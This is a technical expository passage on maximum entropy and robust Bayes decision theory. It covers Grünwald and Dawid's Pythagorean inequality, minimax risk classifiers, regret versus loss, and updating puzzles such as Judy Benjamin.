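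If the loss from quoting P₀ is the same for every outcome, subtracting it shifts all losses by a constant, so the relative problem has the same solutions as the original. The uniform distribution has this property for both log loss and the Brier score. The Brier divergence is squared distance, so the candidate with the largest Brier entropy is the one nearest to the uniform distribution. In the triangle, the candidates with a given average lie on a straight line, and the solution is the point on that line closest to the center. At an average of 0.8, this point is at the end of the line, on the edge of the triangle.

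Other reference distributions lead to different answers. Suppose a forecaster has been quoting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the outcomes −1, 0 and 1, and then learns that the average is 0.25. The nearest candidate is (0.225, 0.3, 0.475), at a squared distance of 0.151. Switching to it lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.151 under every candidate, and no other quote guarantees as large an improvement. But this guarantee covers only the improvement, and the new quote's worst-case loss is 0.679, compared with 0.635 for the quote that is robust under the original loss.

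### The Pythagorean inequality

The size of the guaranteed improvement leads to a geometric test for a saddle point. For a proper score, Grünwald and Dawid's *Pythagorean inequality* is

d(P, P*) + d(P*, P₀) ≤ d(P, P₀) for every candidate P.

Each divergence is an expected loss minus an entropy. The entropy of P cancels in the difference d(P, P₀) − d(P, P*), which leaves the reduction in expected loss from quoting P* instead of P₀ when outcomes follow P. The inequality means that this reduction is at least d(P*, P₀), the reduction when P* itself is true. This is equivalent to the condition that Nature cannot gain by moving away from P*. The inequality therefore holds whenever P* and the act of quoting it form a saddle point for the relative loss. Conversely, if the inequality holds and all the divergences from P₀ are finite, P* and the act of quoting it form a saddle point.

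For the Brier score, the terms in the inequality are the squared side lengths of a triangle with corners P, P* and P₀. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of two sides add up to the square of the third if the angle between them is a right angle, and to less if it is obtuse. With an average of 0.8 again, uniform P₀, P* = (0, 0.2, 0.8) and P = (0.1, 0, 0.9), the two terms on the left are 0.060 and 0.347, which add up to 0.407, while the right side is 0.487. The gap of 0.08 is the difference found earlier between the losses of 0.32 and 0.24 from quoting P*. At an average of 0.25, where the quote is an equalizer, the left and right sides of the inequality are equal for every candidate P.

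Imre Csiszár proved the equality for Kullback–Leibler divergence and known averages in 1975. Later authors extended it to other Bregman divergences, but only under conditions that exclude the Brier score. By allowing an inequality, Grünwald and Dawid cover every loss for which there is a saddle point.

For losses that are not proper scores, regret replaces divergence in the inequality, which can then fail if the Bayes act is badly chosen. One example uses zero-one loss with an average of 0.25, a uniform random guess as the reference act, and the candidate (0, 0.75, 0.25). The reference act has a regret of 0.417 under the candidate and 0.083 under the entropy maximizer. Always guessing 1 has a regret of 0.5 under the candidate, and the inequality fails because 0.5 + 0.083 is more than 0.417. The robust act, which guesses 0 a third of the time, has a regret of 0.333 under the candidate, which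 makes the two sides equal.

The test does not require a convex candidate set. Suppose the candidates are the points on a circle inside the triangle, excluding the circle's interior, and the loss is the Brier score. If the reference point is outside the circle, the nearest candidate passes the test. If it is inside, the lines from the nearest candidate to the reference point and to any other point on the circle form an acute angle, so the test fails and there is no saddle point.

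### Classifiers trained on averages

Machine learning researchers have used these results to design classifiers, which predict a label from features, such as whether an email is spam from the words it contains. Here the act is a rule that assigns a label, possibly at random, to each set of features. The candidate distributions are joint distributions of features and labels, and the averages come from the training data.

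Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, considered candidate distributions with the same distribution of features as the training sample and the same or nearly the same average products of features and labels. Among these, they maximized the conditional entropy, the smallest expected loss achievable by someone who sees the features. This leads to logistic regression, a standard method for estimating label probabilities, under log loss and to ordinary linear regression under squared error. If the averages only have to match within a tolerance, the methods become regularized, meaning they penalize large coefficients.

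With zero-one loss, Farnia and Tse obtained a new classifier, the maximum entropy machine. Finding the fixed linear rule with the fewest errors on the training data is NP-hard, so standard methods replace the error count with a loss that is easier to minimize. Support vector machines, for example, use the hinge loss max{0, 1 − m}, where m is positive if the linear score points to the correct label. The entropy argument instead leads to the loss max{0, (1 − m)/2, −m}, which is also convex. For two labels, 1 and −1, the resulting rule predicts 1 with probability (1 + z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, where z is the linear score. The rule has to randomize because the entropy maximizer can again have several Bayes rules, some of which are not robust.

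In their tests on six public datasets, the maximum entropy machine had the lowest error rate on four, though it tied on three of these. It had a lower error rate than the support vector machine on five datasets, for example 12 percent against 16 on credit data, and a higher one on the sixth, 7 percent against 3. On artificial data with 200 examples and 10,000 features, the error rates were 20.0 percent against 20.6. These 2016 results showed that the method could compete with established linear classifiers, but not that it was generally better.

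When the distribution of features is fixed to match the training sample, every candidate distribution gives probability only to instances in that sample. If other instances can occur, the true distribution is not in the set, so the worst-case loss over the set is not guaranteed to bound the expected loss on new data. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) therefore drops this constraint and keeps only the averages. If the resulting set contains the true distribution, the maximum entropy is an upper bound on the robust rule's expected loss on new cases.

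Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, developed this approach for the probability of error. They let each average differ from its sample value by at most a width λ. If the examples are independent, a formula with known constants gives widths that make the set contain the true distribution with any chosen probability. With ten features between −1 and 1, two labels and 1,000 examples, a width of about 0.116 for every average is enough for 95 percent confidence. With 100,000 examples, the width falls to about 0.012.

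The classifier comes from the straight-line method. The probability of a wrong label must never exceed a linear function of the quantities whose averages are known, and the learning algorithm chooses the coefficients that minimize this function's worst-case expectation. The widths add a penalty of λ times the size of each coefficient, so a quantity with a poorly estimated average has less influence on the classifier. The minimum is the upper bound on the error rate, and calculating it requires no separate test data.

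Mazuelas and colleagues also compared the guarantees. Farnia and Tse had bounded how much using a finite sample could increase their rule's worst-case loss. Their bound is proportional to 1/(ε√n), where n is the number of examples and ε is the tolerance for the averages. But the error in sample averages is usually of order 1/√n, and if ε is that small, the bound does not shrink as n grows. Without the constraint on features, the excess over the best worst-case error rate for the chosen features typically shrinks like 1/√n.

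That best worst-case error rate may still be much higher than the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, if the chosen averages carry little information about the labels. Mazuelas and colleagues proved that the gap disappears in the limit if the features are rich enough and their number grows with the data. For a finite sample, widths that are safe for every distribution are often much larger than the actual errors in the averages, and training with them may produce a poor classifier. Mazuelas and colleagues therefore suggest training with smaller widths and using the larger ones to calculate a bound for the finished classifier.

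## How far the result justifies maximizing entropy

In an early "word of caution", Grünwald and Dawid say they neither advocate nor criticize maximizing entropy or the robust Bayes rule, describing their aim as mathematical unification. Someone who already accepts the robust Bayes rule might treat the theorems as a reason to maximize entropy, but Grünwald and Dawid warn that every minimax rule has problems. They also concede that maximum entropy's conflict with Bayesian updating carries over to their generalized entropies. One referee told them that they "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality" instead of resolving it.

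The theorems' justification for maximizing entropy therefore depends on whether the decision maker should minimize worst-case expected loss, and on the choice of loss function, the set of candidate distributions and when the decision is made.

### Loss or regret

Suppose a coin is either fair or always lands tails, and the loss is log loss in bits. Assigning heads a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit in either case, and any other probability has a higher worst-case expected loss. One bit is the lowest possible expected loss if the coin is fair, but someone who knew that the coin always lands tails would lose nothing, so the regret in that case is one bit.

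A quote of 0.2 for heads limits the regret to 0.322 bits. If the coin always lands tails, the loss is −log₂ 0.8 = 0.322 bits, all of it regret. If the coin is fair, the expected loss is 1.322 bits, of which one bit is unavoidable. A higher quote increases the regret in the first case, and a lower one increases it in the second. However, limiting the regret this way raises the worst-case expected loss from 1 bit to 1.322 bits.

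Grünwald and Dawid treat regret as the loss in a new game, which they call the derived game. Nature may choose a distribution at random, using prior probabilities Π. The smallest expected regret against this prior is

H(P_Π) − average of H(P_θ),

where P_θ is a distribution Nature might choose, P_Π is the mixture of these distributions, and the average uses the same weights. The difference measures how much uncertainty about the outcome one would expect to remove by learning which distribution Nature chose. For the coin, it is largest when the fair coin has prior probability 0.4. The mixture then gives heads a probability of 0.2 and has an entropy of 0.722 bits. Subtracting the average entropy of 0.4 bits leaves 0.322, the same as the smallest worst-case regret.

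For log loss, this equality is the redundancy-capacity theorem of information theory. Redundancy is the extra code length needed when the true distribution is unknown. Capacity is the most information that one use of a noisy channel can carry, where the sender chooses the distribution and the receiver sees only the outcome. Grünwald and Dawid extended the theorem to other losses, under conditions similar to those for the original game. Some statisticians choose default priors by maximizing the same difference. With large samples and suitably regular models, the resulting prior approaches the Jeffreys prior, a standard default.

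Minimizing worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss also changes the answer when the information is a known average. For the outcomes −1, 0 and 1 with an average of 0.25, the maximum entropy quote was (0.216, 0.318, 0.466). Its worst-case regret is 0.489 nats, under the candidate (0, 0.75, 0.25). Quoting (0.202, 0.345, 0.452) lowers the worst-case regret to 0.433 nats but raises the worst-case loss from 1.051 to 1.095 nats.

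The two criteria agree if every distribution Nature can choose has the same entropy, since regret is then the loss minus a constant. Otherwise the choice depends on what the decision maker needs to limit. A firm with limited storage has reason to limit the total length of its files, while a forecaster judged against better-informed rivals has reason to limit regret. Grünwald and Dawid say that regret is often the natural loss in statistical problems. The game still has a solution in those problems, but it does not generally maximize Shannon entropy over the candidates.

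### Before and after a signal

Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. Before quoting a probability that X is 1, the decision maker will see whether a light is on, but doesn't know how often it is on or how it relates to X. The robust plan is to ignore the light and quote 0.9, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.18 under every candidate distribution. No plan guarantees a lower expected loss, because the light may be unrelated to X.

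Now suppose the decision maker waits, sees the light on, and then applies the minimax rule. The light might come on only when X is 0, or only when X is 1, so X = 1 could have any probability. The robust quote is 1/2, with a loss of 0.5, and both are the same if the light is off. The decision maker can foresee this and would do better not to look. The effect is smaller if the light is known to be on half the time. The probability of X = 1 is then between 0.8 and 1 after either signal, and the robust quote is 0.8, with an average loss of 0.20.

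Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, analyzed a similar case with zero-one loss and traced the conflict to two different games. In the first, an imaginary bookie chooses the distribution before the signal appears, and ignoring the signal is optimal. In the second, the bookie chooses after seeing the signal, which helps the bookie more than the decision maker, and quoting 1/2 is optimal. Each game is consistent by itself, but the decision maker must choose between them. If the relation between signal and outcome is a fixed but unknown fact, the first game seems the better model.

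The conflict disappears if the candidate set is *rectangular*, a condition that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced in its general form in 2003. A rectangular set contains every distribution that takes its signal frequencies from one candidate and its conditional probabilities after each signal from any candidate, possibly a different one for each signal. For such a set, a rule that is minimax after each signal is also minimax as a plan. But in the example of the light, adding all these combinations would admit every joint distribution, so the decision maker would have to give up the knowledge that X is 1 with probability 0.9.

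Sometimes the best plan neither ignores the signal nor conditions every candidate on it. Grünwald and Halpern use the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host then opens another door with no prize behind it. The candidates differ in how the host chooses when neither of the other two doors has the prize. If switching carries a small penalty, the best plan is still to switch every time. Someone who ignores the host's choice would stay, and someone who applies minimax after seeing it would switch slightly less than half the time.

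For a convex candidate set, the best plan is a Bayes act against one joint distribution of signals and outcomes. The decision maker can therefore maximize entropy once, in advance, and update that distribution by ordinary conditioning. The entropy to maximize is the conditional entropy used for classifiers in the previous section.

Minimax is often easier to compute when applied only after the data arrive, and economists disagree about when to apply it this way. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, proposes averaging the sets of distributions that remain after each possible result, weighted by how often the result occurs, and testing whether this recovers the original set. For a light that is on half the time, the averages run from 0.8 to 1 instead of equaling 0.9, so the test fails.

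In Lim's example, a policy had an effect of −2 or 2 in a study, with equal probability, and its effect elsewhere may differ by up to 1. The decision maker believes that the effect elsewhere averages zero, so approving the policy has an expected loss of zero. But if the data correctly identify the study effect with probability p, averaging the worst cases after each result gives a loss of 2p − 1, so approval looks worse as the data improve. Lim proves that a set passes the test exactly when its uncertainty concerns only what the data cannot settle and is specified separately for each case the data could reveal. Lim recommends applying minimax after seeing the data only for such sets.

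### Learning that the roll is even

Grünwald and Dawid cite Teddy Seidenfeld (1986) and Jos Uffink (1996) for the conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating. The conflict arises, for example, when a forecaster learns that the latest roll of the die that averages 4.5 is even. Three ways of using this fact lead to three different quotes.

| Method | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition p* on an even roll | 0.133 | 0.280 | 0.587 |
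| Keep the average of 4.5, add that the roll is even, and maximize again | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.466 |
| Condition every candidate, then maximize | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The second method treats 4.5 as the average of the even rolls, but the report concerned all rolls. Seidenfeld showed that the first two methods agree if the new information is only that some event occurred, that information is consistent with the old constraints, and the conditioned distribution still satisfies those constraints. The last condition fails here because the even rolls average 4.91 under p*, not 4.5. Someone who maximizes entropy afresh after each piece of evidence therefore has to decide, without guidance from the theorems, which old constraints still apply.

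The first method is ordinary Bayesian updating, but the guarantee for p* covers only the loss on predictions made before learning whether the face is even. If two is the only even face the die shows, the conditioned quote loses 2.02 nats on an even roll, while the uniform quote loses 1.10.

### Judy Benjamin

The best-known puzzle about updating by maximum entropy comes from Van Fraassen (1981), *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. Her Blue Army and the opposing Red Army each have a headquarters area and a second area, and she assigns probability 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. An officer radios her that she may or may not be in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability that she is in the Red headquarters area is 3/4.

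The natural reaction is to leave the probability of Blue territory at 1/2, since the officer said nothing about it. The rule of minimizing Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution raises it to 0.533. If the new probability of Blue is b, the divergence is

b log 2b + (1 − b) log 2(1 − b) + 0.131(1 − b).

The first two terms measure the change in the probability of Blue, and their sum is smallest at b = 1/2. The last term measures the change in the odds within Red territory from even to three to one, weighted by the probability of being there. Raising the probability of Blue makes this term smaller, so the total is smallest at a value of b above 1/2.

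The effect grows as the officer's figure moves further from 1/2. A figure of 7/8 gives Blue a probability of about 0.58, and the limit is 2/3 as the figure approaches 1. By symmetry, a figure of 1/4 has the same effect as 3/4. Any figure except 1/2 makes Judy more confident that she is in friendly territory, which van Fraassen joked seemed like wishful thinking. She could therefore predict the change before the officer speaks.

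Peter Williams, who had defended the rule, replied that the limit is correct. If the figure is 1, Judy learns that she is not in the second Red area, and ordinary conditioning on that gives Blue a probability of 2/3. If her probability for Blue should vary continuously with the figure, it must start to rise somewhere before 1. Van Fraassen conceded that this might be the beginning of a justification. But the argument does not show that the rise should start as soon as the figure moves away from 1/2.

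Philosophers still disagree about the case. Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend the answer 1/2 using Jeffrey's rule, which assigns new probabilities to a set of exclusive possibilities and leaves the probabilities conditional on each one unchanged. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, tries to make sense of the maximum entropy answer.

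The officer's statement is equivalent to a mean-value constraint, and the candidates include every probability of Blue from 0 to 1. In the game from the previous section, the aim is to improve on the old quote under all of them. Keeping Blue at 1/2 and changing only the odds within Red lowers the expected log loss by 0.131 nats if Judy is certainly in Red territory, but by nothing if she is certainly in Blue. Also raising Blue to 0.533 lowers the loss by 0.063 nats in both cases. The extra probability is a hedge and need not be a belief about where she is. Grünwald recommends reading maximum entropy distributions in general as strategies for a particular game, which may be poor guides to other decisions.

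This leaves open whether Judy is playing that game. Her old probability of 1/2 for Blue serves only as a benchmark and doesn't restrict the candidate set. If she thinks it still holds, she should add it as a constraint. Only one candidate then remains, with probabilities of 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red headquarters and 1/8 for the other Red area. The answer also depends on the loss. Under the Brier score, the same hedging argument raises the probability of Blue to 0.556.

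### An argument for log loss

Objective Bayesians hold that evidence, together with general norms, largely determines how strongly a person should believe things. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Landes and Williamson (2013) use worst-case loss to defend three such norms: beliefs should be probabilities, should fit the evidence about physical chances, and should otherwise be as noncommittal as possible. Earlier defenses used a different argument for each norm. Landes and Williamson let the decision maker hold any degrees of belief, including ones that are not probabilities, and aim to show that violating a norm raises the worst-case expected loss.

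They need a loss function for someone who does not know what decisions lie ahead. They propose four conditions for such a default:

- Fully believing a true proposition costs nothing.
- The loss grows as belief in the true proposition falls.
- The loss depends only on the belief in that proposition.
- Losses on unrelated propositions add up.

Let f(x) be the loss from believing a truth to degree x. If two unrelated propositions have degrees of belief x and y, their conjunction has degree xy, so the last condition requires f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only functions that satisfy this and the other conditions are f(x) = −k log x, where k is positive.

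The argument relies mainly on the last two conditions. The Brier score violates the third when there are more than two outcomes, because it also depends on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability. Someone who sees no reason for losses to add up can reject the fourth. Even if all four conditions are reasonable for a default loss, the guarantee covers only that loss, and the decision may turn out to involve a different one.

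The argument also doesn't single out Shannon entropy by itself. To evaluate beliefs that may not be probabilities, Landes and Williamson add up losses over many ways of dividing the possibilities. Different weights on these divisions produce different entropies. In one example, four states have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their expected value must be 1.7. Maximizing the entropy that weights all divisions equally gives the first state a probability of 0.533, while maximizing Shannon entropy gives it 0.549.

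Landes and Williamson prefer standard entropy because its result stays the same when someone adds an unrelated proposition to the language. With equal weights, such an addition changes the result from 0.533 to 0.530. They conjecture that, among suitable weightings, only those that lead to standard entropy avoid this problem. They conclude that the standard maximizer is a permissible and natural choice if the evidence allows it, though other sufficiently noncommittal distributions are also rational.

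*Invariant Equivocation* compares this position with a rival from the philosopher George Masterton, who would maximize entropy over distributions on the candidate set and then take the average candidate. His method is noncommittal about which candidate is true rather than about the outcome. If the probability of heads can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, it gives 1/4, while maximizing entropy over the candidates themselves gives 1/2.

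### The candidate set and excessive caution

Maximum entropy can give different probabilities when people describe the same possibilities differently. In an example of Grünwald's, one person distinguishes outcomes 1, 2 and 3, while another sees only whether the outcome is 1. With no other information, maximizing entropy gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 for the first person and 1/2 for the second.

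In the gambling version of the game, these people bet at different odds. The first can buy three tickets with equal payoffs, and the second can buy two. If the ticket for "2 or 3" pays half as much as the ticket for 1, the second person also gets 1/3. Grünwald proved that the answers agree whenever the odds match in this way. For a die, symmetry suggests equal odds for the six faces. Where nothing suggests suitable odds, he advises against using maximum entropy for predictions that depend on the odds.

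Critics also call minimax too pessimistic, since a single unfavorable candidate distribution, however implausible, can determine the act. Grünwald and Halpern reply that the minimax act is often the Bayes act against a maximum entropy distribution, which few people consider pessimistic. This reply may help defend minimax, but it would be circular to use minimax to justify maximum entropy as well.

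A small change to the die problem shows how much information the caution can waste. Suppose the forecaster is told only that the average is between 3.5 and 4.5. The uniform distribution, whose average is 3.5, fits this report, so it maximizes Shannon entropy and is the robust quote under log loss. The forecaster therefore quotes exactly what someone with no report would quote. Minimizing regret would make some use of the report. The uniform quote has its largest regret, 1.792 nats, if the die always shows four, and giving four a slightly higher probability reduces the worst-case regret.
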